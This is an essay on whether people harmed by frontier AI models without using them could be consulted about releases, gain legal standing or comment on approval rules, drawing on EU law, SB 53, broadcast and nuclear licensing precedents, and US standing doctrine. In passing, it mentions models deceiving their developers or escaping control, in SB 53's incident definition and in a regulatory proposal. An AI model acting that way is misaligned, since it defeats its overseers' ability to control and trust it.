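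Under the reported terms, a developer could go to court if the government wrongly blocked its model, but a hospital that thought the government had wrongly allowed a model's release would have no equivalent right, and no right to be heard before the decision. The safeguards that the Center for American Progress recommends have a similar gap. It wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override whenever an administration restricts a model, because it fears that a president could punish companies he dislikes. That fear seems reasonable after the summer of 2026, but the safeguards wouldn't apply if an official approved a risky model to help a favoured company.

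### Laws that mention affected people

Other laws do name affected people, or at least the general public. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act are binding. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a convenient way to show they comply with the Act. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has an AI convention that binds states that ratify it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, includes a channel for reports from the public.

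| Provision | Who should be heard | When | What follows if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | People whose personal data an organisation will process, or their representatives, "where appropriate" | During an impact assessment, before high-risk processing begins | A regulator can fine the organisation, which can argue that asking was not appropriate |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 and recital 96 | Representatives of groups likely to be affected, independent experts and civil society, all optional | Before certain organisations start using a high-risk system | Nothing, because only the written assessment is compulsory |
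| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Nobody in particular; community consultation is one of several research methods on offer | While the developer assesses a model's risks | Nothing, if the developer gathers its information in other ways |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 16 | Stakeholders, especially people whose rights may be affected, "where appropriate" | While risks are being assessed and reduced | No complaint to an international body is open to individuals |
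| Council of Europe convention, Article 19 | The public and a range of stakeholders, "as appropriate" | When important questions about AI arise | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Any member of the public who reports a critical safety incident | After the incident | The state may review the report but does not have to |

The GDPR comes closest to requiring companies to consult the people they affect, and it covers many non-users. If a company collects a woman's photograph to train a model, she is a "data subject" (a person whose data is processed), even if she has never used a chatbot. Losing work to the model doesn't make a translator a data subject. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, describe the duty to consult as significant on paper, but add that official guidelines suggest a simple survey could satisfy it. Regulators also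 don't examine every impact assessment, so a company that consults nobody may never have to explain why.

Article 27 of the AI Act covers the use of AI systems, not the release of models. Before using certain high-risk systems, a "deployer" (an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a public agency or a bank that scores borrowers) must write down who is likely to be affected and how the system could harm them. Recital 96, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, adds that deployers "could" involve representatives of the people affected. A bank might therefore consult people about a credit-scoring tool built on a frontier model, even if the developer consulted nobody about the model itself. The duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest.

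Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code's safety chapter explains how. The chapter suggests interviews, surveys and community consultations as ways to study a model's effects on people, including vulnerable groups, but it lists them alongside literature reviews and expert panels, so a developer that relied on experts instead would still comply.

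The AI Act also creates an advisory forum to give the Commission outside advice on applying the law. Its membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, so it could give affected groups some influence over general rules. But members must have recognised expertise in AI. Kaminski and Malgieri worry that this favours policy specialists over people who know the harms from experience. A refuge worker who understands stalking very well could easily fail to qualify.

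The convention's two articles apply to governments. Article 16 requires states to manage AI's risks through measures that take account of affected people's perspectives where appropriate. Under Article 19, which is broader, states should seek public discussion of important questions about AI. A government could satisfy Article 19 by holding a national debate on AI policy, even if it approved every model in private.

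Anyone, including non-users, can report a critical safety incident through California's channel, but few non-users will have one to report. Such an incident is roughly one in which a model causes death or injury by escaping control, contributes to a catastrophe, or deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The harm to the women and children in Grok's sexualised images would not qualify, and the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal probably would not either. Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments for each new model, and every frontier developer must give people a way to contact it, but both can appear on the day of release, after the developer has already decided to release the model. The Senate draft would override state AI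 laws, so the channel may not last.

### Why the duties are so weak

Kaminski and Malgieri surveyed enacted and proposed laws on AI and personal data in the EU and the United States, and found that most use permissive wording, under which organisations "may" consult affected people or should do so "to the extent possible". They know of no law that requires a company or agency to adopt what those people recommend. Almost none of the laws explain what it means to represent a group, so a company can decide who speaks for the people it might harm.

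Kaminski and Malgieri attribute this to an odd alliance of campaigners and lawmakers. The campaigners wanted affected communities to govern technology, sometimes with the power to refuse it. The lawmakers preferred light regulation and wanted companies to manage their own risks. Consultation appealed to both groups, but the laws mostly followed the lawmakers' version, in which outsiders help a company reduce the risks of a product it has already chosen to build. The explanation is plausible and fits the timing that Kallina and colleagues found in practice, but Kaminski and Malgieri infer it from the laws and the politics around them and don't test it against other explanations.

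Drafts also tend to get weaker. In December 2023, California's privacy regulator circulated draft rules that would have required a business to explain why if it hadn't consulted outsiders about certain uses of AI. Under the November 2024 version, a business only "may" involve them. The federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have gone further by requiring companies to record which stakeholder recommendations they rejected and why. That is close to a duty to answer stakeholders, but Congress didn't pass the bill.

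Some government agencies face stronger rules. In Washington State and Colorado, a state agency that intends to use facial recognition must take public comments, hold at least three community meetings and consider the issues people raise, which gives a formal voice to people who will never operate the software. The agency must also publish a report on the technology's likely effects, including on marginalised communities. Seattle's city departments need council approval before acquiring surveillance technology, and a working group assesses each request for its effect on civil liberties. At least five of the group's seven members must come from organisations that serve communities with a history of disproportionate surveillance.

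Such rules are easier to write for an agency buying a camera system than for a company releasing a frontier model. The agency has a defined territory, one main use for the technology and residents it already answers to. A frontier developer can't list all the uses of its model, and many of the people affected live in other countries. The local record is also mixed. Kaminski and Malgieri cite a national study that casts doubt on the usefulness of many of the community boards that advise American police forces. The boards often lack money and technical help, and their advice is usually not binding.

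Lack of resources would be a bigger problem for frontier models. None of the laws Kaminski and Malgieri examined explicitly funds affected people to take part, though several promote "AI literacy" among the public. A trade union can pay someone to read a long technical report on a new model, but people whose photographs have been misused usually have no organisation with a budget for that. If a developer pays them instead, they may find it harder to oppose the release. Even a funded group could wear itself out by commenting on every new model, especially if nothing changed. Kaminski and Malgieri therefore want affected people to have more influence over general policy, so that they don't have to repeat the same argument about each system.

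## Could affected non-users have legal standing?

Standing is the legal right to take part in an agency's proceeding or to bring a case in court, and the tests for the two differ. Congress can let almost anyone take part in an agency's proceeding. But the Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court interprets as requiring the claimant to have a personal stake in the outcome.

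The two tests can produce opposite results. In *Envirocare of Utah v. NRC* (1999), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to turn away a company that wanted to oppose a competitor's licence, although a court might well have accepted the company's lost business as enough of a stake. Conversely, a non-user may have a right to argue before an agency but no right to appeal in court after losing there.

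### Viewers against a television station

The leading American case on admitting the public to a licensing decision concerned WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. Almost 45% of people in its main service area were Black. According to a complaint, in 1955 the station cut off a network programme featuring the top lawyer of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and put up a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". More complaints followed. When WLBT applied to renew its licence in 1958, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) delayed its decision because of the complaints but eventually granted the renewal. When WLBT applied again in 1964, the United Church of Christ's communications office, a local congregation and two civil rights leaders asked to intervene. They had monitored a typical week of the station's programmes.

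The FCC refused because it recognised only two kinds of injury, economic loss and electrical interference, and thought the petitioners had no greater interest than any other member of the public. It also feared that a "host of parties" would clog its proceedings. It renewed the licence for one year without a hearing, on condition that WLBT stop discriminating.

The D.C. Circuit reversed the decision. Burger (1966), in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC*, pointed out that the FCC's test would admit a manufacturer that competed with the station's owner only in selling appliances, but not the station's audience. The FCC had a duty to protect the public, but after ten years of complaints he no longer believed it could do so without help. He also doubted that many people would take part, because doing so was expensive. The FCC needed to admit only "responsible representatives"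 of the audience, such as churches, unions and civic associations, and it could make rules about how many it needed.

The FCC vacated its order and granted the petition, but after a hearing it renewed WLBT's licence again in 1968. The D.C. Circuit threw out that renewal in 1969, five years after the original petition. The petitioners would have lost if they had been able to argue only before the agency.

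But viewers in Jackson were more like customers than affected non-users. Burger compared them with electricity consumers and bus passengers, and he relied partly on the idea that broadcasters owe the public something in return for free use of the public airwaves. Frontier developers have no such franchise. Burger also thought public participation mattered most at renewal, when viewers had at least three years of programmes to judge. Some model releases resemble a renewal. If xAI launched another image feature, for example, the women whose photographs Grok altered would have plenty of evidence to offer. Releasing a model with a new kind of capability is more like granting a first licence, because people can only forecast its effects.

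### "Any person whose interest may be affected"

Nuclear licensing covers non-users more directly, because a person can live beside a reactor without buying its electricity. Section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to grant a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected" by a licensing proceeding. In one early case, reproduced in Environmental Law Reporter (1974), the petitioners included BPI, a group whose members lived in the zone that a major accident at a nuclear plant would contaminate.

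The NRC later developed this idea into a presumption. When a company applies to build or operate a power reactor, the NRC generally presumes standing for anyone who lives or often spends time within about 50 miles of it. These people don't have to show that an accident is likely or trace how radiation would reach them. For projects with less potential to harm people off-site, the distance is shorter or the presumption doesn't apply.

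BPI argued that an affected interest was all the Act required. The court disagreed and, as Environmental Law Reporter's *BPI v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* summarises the ruling, let the agency also demand that petitioners specify what they disputed and on what basis. The NRC treats these as two separate requirements, "standing" and "contention admissibility". A contention is an issue that the petitioner wants the hearing to resolve. eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability* (2026), the online text of the NRC's hearing rules, lists what petitioners must do for each one:

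- state a specific issue of law or fact and briefly explain its basis
- show that the issue is within the scope of the proceeding and material to a finding the NRC must make
- give the facts or expert opinions they will rely on, with sources
- show a genuine dispute with the applicant, usually by citing the parts of the application they think are wrong or incomplete

A petitioner with standing needs one admissible contention to become a party. If someone else has already secured a hearing, the presiding officer may also admit a person without standing who would help develop a sound record.

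The 50-mile rule would be fairly easy to adapt to frontier models. Instead of using distance, Congress could presume standing for people in an occupation whose tasks the developer had tested the model on, or for organisations that represent victims of image abuse. The contention test would keep out many more people. A refuge worker who knows how stalkers operate would have to find the relevant passage in the developer's safety documents and explain what was wrong with it. She would need those documents before the decision, and probably funding for an expert. If Congress told the agency to consider only catastrophic risks, a translator's evidence about lost work would be immaterial.

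Harm that depends on a criminal may also be too remote to count, and courts have disagreed about this in nuclear cases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack when licensing plants, because it thought the link between its licence and an attack was too remote. In 2006, the federal appeals court for the western states rejected that position in a case about a fuel store in California. Three years later, the appeals court that covers New Jersey accepted it for an older reactor there. A developer could make the same argument to exclude evidence about stalkers or fraudsters.

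#### Changes since 2024

Congress and the president have pressed the NRC to move faster. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 requires the NRC to finish hearings on certain applications within two years of accepting them for review. An executive order of May 2025 set an 18-month limit for a final decision on any new reactor. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) concluded that the existing hearing schedule would usually exceed that limit by a wide margin. The commission proposed new deadlines in March 2026, and the final rule took effect on 3 December.

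The rule sorts cases into three tracks by complexity. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) explains that hearings will start as soon as practicable after the NRC admits a contention, instead of waiting for its staff to finish their technical review. Petitioners may therefore have to argue their case before they see the staff's full analysis, though they also have a better chance of influencing it. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, a newsletter for investors, gives the time limits:

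| Track | Time to request a hearing | Target for completion, counted from the hearing notice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

The tests for standing and contentions stay the same. The NRC dropped plans to decide the two in separate rounds and to require more evidence at the outset, and people can still represent themselves. But having only 30 days to find an expert and write an admissible contention makes those tests harder to meet.

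The NRC also holds "mandatory" hearings on some reactor applications even when nobody objects. In 2026 it made these much less formal. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) describes a meeting that replaces the old hearing. As a form of participation, such a meeting is closer to comment than to intervention.

According to Gayed, the NRC expects about 15 proceedings a year to attract hearing requests. It expects to grant requests in about 60% of them and expects about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing. Tens of millions of Americans live within 50 miles of a reactor, yet a generous rule on standing has not produced the flood that the FCC feared in the 1960s. Perhaps few people object, or the contention test and the cost deter those who do. For frontier models, speed would be a bigger problem than the number of requests. Even the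 fastest nuclear track takes about five months, while the government cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks of its planned release date.

### What a federal court requires

The modern test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A claimant must show an injury that is concrete, personal, and actual or imminent. They must be able to trace it to the conduct they are challenging, and a ruling in their favour must be likely to redress it. In *Lujan*, a conservation group challenged the government's decision that a duty to protect endangered species did not apply to projects it funded abroad. Two members had travelled to see threatened animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to go back "some day", which the Supreme Court found too vague. Affected non-users would always face a further problem Justice Antonin Scalia described, that standing is ordinarily "substantially more difficult" to establish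 for people who object to how the government regulates somebody else.

To see how the test would work, suppose Congress had set up an agency to approve frontier models and a non-user asked a court to overturn an approval.

#### A target of misuse

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) helps show whether a woman whose photograph a stranger has already altered has suffered a concrete injury. TransUnion, a credit agency, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Supreme Court let those people claim damages because their injury resembled defamation. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files and the risk that someone would see them had not materialised. If Grok posted the altered picture publicly, the woman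 is like the 1,853. If the user kept it on his phone and she found out later, a court might treat her like the 6,332, although she could argue that making the image itself invaded her privacy.

She would have more trouble showing that a court could remedy the harm. Overturning the approval would not remove the picture, and it would protect her in future only if she was likely to become a target again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a motorist choked by police could not get an order against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that they were likely to choke him again.

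Before the release, she can only predict that she will be harmed. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they often spoke to foreigners whom the government was likely to monitor. The Supreme Court required a harm that was "certainly impending" and rejected their "speculative chain of possibilities". For the claimants to be harmed, the government would have to target one of their contacts, choose this law over others, obtain a court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contact's messages, and capture the claimants' own words among them. The claimants had also paid for travel to meet people in person, but the majority held that paying to avoid a speculative harm did not create standing.

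The chain of events is similar for a possible deepfake target. Someone must want a sexual image of her, choose this model over another tool, and get past its filters. She could cite a footnote in *Clapper* where the Court acknowledges that it has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead of near-certainty. That might help a celebrity whose pictures users alter every day, but probably not a private person.

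A few months after *Clapper*, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed a very large surveillance programme under the same law. The claimants had lost partly because the facts they needed were secret. Non-users trying to prove that a model was dangerous would have the same problem if the evidence was in classified tests.

#### A displaced worker

A translator can show injury more easily, since courts readily accept lost income as concrete. Causation looks harder to show, because her clients decide for themselves whether to replace her. But the Supreme Court allows claims that depend on other people's choices when those choices are predictable. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged the EPA's approval of Californian rules for carmakers. The Court let them sue because fewer petrol cars would obviously mean lower petrol sales.

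*Mendoza v. Perez* (2014) may be even more useful to the translator. American herders challenged the US labour department's rules on hiring foreign herders, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that more competition for jobs was an injury. The translator could argue that approving a model that translates well also brings a new competitor into her market. This would be a new use of the case, and the agency would reply that software is a tool that translators use too. Still, she might have a better chance of challenging an approval than of winning compensation.

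Redress is probably her weakest point. If five similar models were already on sale, her clients could use one of them, and blocking the sixth would preserve little or none of her work. She would also have to show that the statute arguably protects the kind of interest she is asserting. A law about biological weapons and cyberattacks probably does not protect translators' fees.

#### People who deal with the consequences

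*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) is the closest Supreme Court case to a challenge by non-users. Doctors who opposed abortion objected when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made it easier to obtain mifepristone, a drug used to end pregnancies. They did not prescribe or take the drug, and the FDA required nothing of them. They argued that looser rules would cause more complications and that having to treat the patients would take up their time and might violate their consciences.

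All nine justices ruled against the doctors and their associations. Federal law already protected doctors from having to perform abortions against their consciences, and the other claimed links between the FDA's decisions and harm to doctors were too speculative or remote. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that doctors can't challenge a safety rule merely because it may bring them more injured patients. The associations had spent money on studies and campaigns against the drug, but that didn't give them standing either. The Court accepted that perhaps nobody would be able to sue, and said the doctors could take their objections to the FDA, the president and Congress.

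Refuge workers and bank fraud teams would be in much the same position as the doctors. A release may increase their workload, but a federal court would probably not hear a challenge based on the extra work. An agency could still invite their evidence, so they may need a statutory right to be heard by the agency more than access to a court.

### Counting victims whom nobody can name

An association can sue for its members if at least one of them would have standing, the case is relevant to the association's purpose, and the members don't have to take part individually. With enough members, harm to at least one of them may be almost certain even though each person's risk is tiny.

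The D.C. Circuit accepted this reasoning in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that let farmers keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The court first found that the group lacked standing, then reversed itself. By one estimate, the rule gave each person a 1-in-200,000 lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer. NRDC had almost half a million members, and the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer because of the rule.

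Dividing 500,000 by 200,000 gives an expected 2.5 cases, so the upper end of the judges' range presumably reflects a higher estimate of the risk. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one member gets cancer is 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92%. NRDC had standing but lost on other grounds.

A hypothetical association of women with photographs online has 200,000 members, each with a 1-in-50,000 chance that someone will use a new model to make a sexual image of her. These figures are invented. The expected number of victims is 200,000 ÷ 50,000 = 4, and the chance of at least one is about 98%. On these figures, the association would have a stronger case than NRDC did.

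But the calculation leaves out what offenders would have done without the model. If three in four would have used another tool, the release adds only one expected victim, and the chance of at least one falls to 63%. Victims also tend to come in groups, for instance when one boy alters pictures of his classmates. If all four expected victims are due to the release but each offender targets ten members, the expected number of offenders is only 0.4, and the chance that at least one member becomes a victim is about 33%. Neither complication applies to skin cancer, because ultraviolet radiation involves no offenders who could switch tools or target a group. Scientists had also measured the effects of ultraviolet radiation for decades, whereas nobody has a reliable rate of misuse for a model that is not yet public.

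Later cases have also made statistical standing harder to establish. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a case about warning systems for low tyre pressure, the D.C. Circuit required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included. A person whose risk doubles from one in a million to two in a million would meet the first condition but probably not the second.

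In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups sued because the US Forest Service had exempted small timber projects from public notice, comment and appeal. One of the groups, the Sierra Club, had more than 700,000 members, and the dissenting justices thought that some of them were bound to visit an affected forest. The majority required the groups to name a member whom a particular project would harm. It also held that losing the chance to comment is not enough for standing without a concrete interest that the comment would have protected.

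The majority in *Summers* made an exception where the challenged activity affects every member. NRDC's case may fall under this exception, since all its members live under the same ozone layer. The women's association could argue that a model which can alter any photograph exposes all its members too. But exposure to a small risk is not the same as harm, and after *Clapper* the association would probably have to show why the criminals who create the risk are likely to act. It would have a stronger case if it found one member whom users of the developer's previous model had targeted repeatedly.

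### No agency decision, nothing to review

At present, a court would not reach these tests in a non-user's case, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people challenge "agency action", and a company that releases its own model is not an agency. A victim can sue the company for damages under other laws, but can't ask a court to review whether the company listened to the right people before the release. Courts can generally review even a government decision only once it is final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences.

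The clearance of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 would probably fail that test, because the White House maintained that companies needed no permission. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did have legal consequences, and lifting them came close to approving a release. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from review under the 1946 Act.

Non-users would find it even harder to challenge an agency's failure to act. Death row prisoners asked the FDA to stop states from executing people with drugs it hadn't approved for that purpose. The FDA declined, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If an official decided not to examine a worrying model, a court would probably refuse to review that decision when a non-user challenged it.

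Congress would therefore have to create a decision for non-users to challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that approval of model releases would need new legislation anyway, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to authorise agencies clearly on major economic and political questions. They use the NRC, the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration as models, drawing on the NRC for accident prevention, such as features that would stop a model from escaping its developer's control. The procedural safeguards they mention are for "potentially aggrieved AI developers", but a statute that borrowed from the NRC could also borrow section 189(a).

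Congress can't abolish the constitutional test for standing, but it can make the test easier to meet. Scalia's opinion in *Lujan* gives the example of someone who lives next to the site of a planned dam. That person may sue if the government licenses the dam without a required environmental study, even though they can't prove that the study would have changed the decision. If a statute gave deepfake targets a right to a hearing before a model's release, they likewise wouldn't have to prove that the hearing would have stopped it. They would still have to show that a concrete interest is at risk, which is harder for someone whose photograph is one among billions than for someone who lives next to a dam site.

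A right to information might work better. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters could sue over an organisation's undisclosed donors and spending because federal law entitled the public to that information. If a law required developers to publish a model's test results before release, a person who needed them to protect herself could argue that withholding them was itself the injury. *TransUnion* has made this argument harder, because the Court now looks for some practical consequence of the missing information. The federal test does not bind state courts, so a state that set up its own approval system could let more people sue.

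### Individual concern in the European Union

People who challenge an EU institution's decision directly in the EU's courts face an even stricter test. Unless the decision is addressed to them, they usually have to show that it is of "direct and individual concern" to them. Individual concern means that the decision affects them because of some characteristic or circumstance that sets them apart from everyone else. In *Plaumann* (1963), the Court of Justice rejected a clementine importer's challenge because anyone could take up that business. Claimants don't have to show individual concern when they challenge certain general rules that need no further implementation, but the rules must still affect them directly.

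Widespread harm makes it harder to sue. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several countries argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak to protect their farms and homes. The Court of Justice rejected the case because climate change affects everyone in some way, and being affected differently did not single these families out. Translators and women with photographs online would probably get the same result if they challenged a European Commission decision about a model. They might do better in a national court, which can refer questions about the validity of EU decisions to the Court of Justice.

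Environmental law offers another possible route to standing. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, which the EU and most European countries have joined, gives people rights to environmental information, participation in decisions and access to justice. It treats environmental organisations that meet national requirements as having an interest in a decision, so they don't have to find a member who will suffer harm. Since 2023, a group of at least 4,000 people from five or more EU countries has also been able to ask an EU institution to reconsider an act that may break environmental law. The convention might apply to a permit for a data centre, but it would not cover the release of a model merely because people could misuse it.

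## Would notice-and-comment rulemaking give them influence?

Anyone may comment on a proposed federal rule in the United States, including people who would lack standing to challenge it in court. A translator or a deepfake victim can comment without a lawyer and without proving that the rule will harm her.

Notice-and-comment rulemaking comes from section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. It must consider the relevant points in the comments and publish a statement of the final rule's basis and purpose. Since a 1973 case about cement plants, courts have also expected agencies to disclose the scientific data behind a proposal so that people can criticise it.

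The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't expressly require an agency to answer comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how courts added this duty, at first as part of judging whether a rule was reasonable. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court described the duty as a procedural requirement, but only for "significant" comments.

Once the rule is final, a person with standing can ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious". An agency can lose if it ignored an important aspect of the problem, relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, or gave reasons that contradict the evidence. An agency that loses often has to explain its decision again, and it may adopt the same rule with better reasons.

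A commenter has no personal right to a reply. The agency can group similar comments and answer them together without naming anyone, and Levin doubts that a missing reply would give the commenter standing. But a person who does have standing can rely on an issue that somebody else raised, so a refuge worker who could not bring a case herself might still supply the argument that wins someone else's.

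### One model or all of them

The notice-and-comment requirement in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act applies to rules, and approving a single model would not be a rule. The Act classes a licence as an "order", meaning a decision in a particular matter, and gives the public no general right to comment on orders. If Congress created an agency to approve frontier models, the agency could approve each one after consulting only the developer.

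The criteria for approval are different because they would apply to every developer. They would specify which tests a model must pass, what results block a release and which safeguards are required. Mark and Scher conclude that such criteria would probably be substantive rules, so the agency would normally have to take comments on them.

Notice-and-comment rulemaking suits non-users in some ways. The agency can consider comments without a finished model awaiting release, and one successful comment can affect every later model. But commenters have to foresee the harm. If an agency had written its criteria before chatbots could edit photographs, it might have left out sexualised images, and few people would have noticed the gap. Section 553 lets people petition an agency to amend a rule, which would be useful after an episode like Grok's, but the agency can refuse, and courts rarely overturn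 a refusal.

An agency might also avoid writing general criteria. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court largely left agencies free to choose between making policy by rule and developing it case by case. An AI regulator could develop its standards through individual approvals, without ever publishing a proposal for non-users to comment on. To prevent this, Congress would have to require the agency to set its criteria by rule before it approved any model.

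### How an AI regulator could skip the comments

Even a genuine rule may be exempt, because section 553 doesn't apply "to the extent" that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. Mark and Scher think it's foreseeable that AI approval rules would fall under this exemption. The classified hacking tests in the executive order of June 2026 probably would, since the National Security Agency uses them. Congress has separately exempted most export controls from section 553. However, a test of whether a model will make a fake nude from a stranger's photograph has no obvious military function. Because of the words "to the extent", an agency could keep its weapons tests secret and still have to take comments on the rest.

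Policy statements, in which an agency explains how it intends to use its discretion without binding anybody, are exempt too. An agency may still invite comments on them, as the US AI Safety Institute did with its draft guidance on the misuse of AI models. The GETTING-Plurality Research Network's *GETTING-Plurality Public Comment on U.S. AI Safety Institute Guidance* objected that the draft left too much to developers' own risk thresholds, named the practices concerned and asked for public release criteria set well in advance. The comment was precise and addressed a question that matters to non-users, but the guidance was voluntary, so section 553 didn't oblige the institute to answer. A court can disregard the "policy statement" label if an agency treats its guidance as binding, but only after somebody with standing sues.

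The broadest exemption lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", which means they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Mark and Scher cite a case in which the D.C. Circuit let aviation agencies skip notice and comment in 2003 for rules on revoking the licences of pilots they considered security risks, more than a year after the September 11 attacks. The same court has also written that it accepts the exemption "only reluctantly". A newly discovered way to make a released model write working attack code would be a good reason to use the exemption. The general speed of AI progress would be a weaker reason, because an agency could cite it for any rule on AI.

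An agency that relies on good cause often issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once, and invites comments afterwards. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court accepted a final rule made this way. Levin broadly agrees with the result, if the agency answers the late comments properly, but he grants that officials are less likely to change a rule once it is in force. The delay would matter more than usual for frontier models, because interim criteria could govern several releases before the agency read any comments.

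Mark and Scher want Congress to go further and exempt AI approval rules from the comment procedure, from White House review and from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires White House approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more people. They argue that model designs and safety techniques will change faster than an agency can revise its criteria, and that each revision would restart the process. An agency still using last year's tests might approve a dangerous model because the tests don't cover what it can do. Congress would have to state the exemption expressly, because a later statute can't override section 553 by implication (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

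Mark and Scher are right that a regulator has to be able to act quickly on a dangerous new capability, but the good-cause exception already covers most emergencies. The comment period is also among the shorter steps by their own figures. Congress could save more time by waiving the two White House reviews and the paperwork approval, and non-users would lose much less. Mark and Scher also overstate the burden when they write that agencies must respond to all comments, because the duty covers only significant ones. They don't consider what an agency would lose by not hearing from the people its criteria are meant to protect.

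### Do comments change rules?

Comments do change rules, though less often than agencies' replies might suggest. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, and uses language models to match claims in the comments with individual provisions. When a comment concerned a provision that the agency later modified, the new text adopted the comment's wording in 10.8% of cases and its substance in another 11.8%. For provisions that the agency added, the figures were 26% and 32%.

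These percentages exclude provisions that stayed the same, so they don't measure an average commenter's chance of success. The researchers could link only about 18% of all comments to any agency response. Human reviewers confirmed 80% of a sample of cases marked as direct borrowing, but even a correct match doesn't prove that the comment caused the change.

An agency can also respond to a comment without changing its rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by the political scientist Love of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. *When Will They Listen?*, an older study of rules with large economic effects, found changes on 42% of the issues that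 commenters raised. Agencies granted more than half of the requests for clearer wording alone, but significantly fewer of the requests for substantive changes.

*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examines whether attention from commenters affects individual requirements in proposed rules. The study covers 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings and 12,243 obligations extracted from the proposals, such as deadlines and reporting duties. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. The difference may reflect commenters' influence, or controversial rules may simply change more. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.83 to 2.87, so the true effect could be nothing or quite large.

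Fan and Yao also found that commenters addressed only 684 of the obligations, or 5.6%, and that most of the revisions were to obligations nobody had mentioned. The EPA revised obligations that drew support (68.3%) about as often as those that drew opposition (62.3%). If officials were tallying comments for and against, opposition should have led to more changes. The sample is weighted towards prominent rules from one agency, and Fan and Yao don't know how many relevant comments their matching missed.

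#### Business, money and expertise

The best-known evidence on whose comments matter is *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), which covers over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It compares what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between proposal and final version. Business comments had an important influence on the final rules, but other comments didn't. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. The rules came from labour and transport agencies, so the result may not hold for an agency with a different mission.

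More recent work suggests that expertise explains much of this advantage. In the draft paper *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) analysed 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, and identified more than 6,000 organisations. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and more likely to see their text reappear in the agency's explanation of the final rule, while having more members didn't help. Legal and technical sophistication explained much of the link between wealth and success, but campaign donations and total lobbying spending did not.

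The measure is imperfect because an agency can repeat a bank's argument in its explanation without changing the rule. But if the result is right, a charity for abuse victims would gain more from an expert and a lawyer than from another 10,000 supporters. Carpenter and colleagues similarly suggest subsidies for poorer organisations, with the caveat that sophistication must actually cause success.

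#### Numbers

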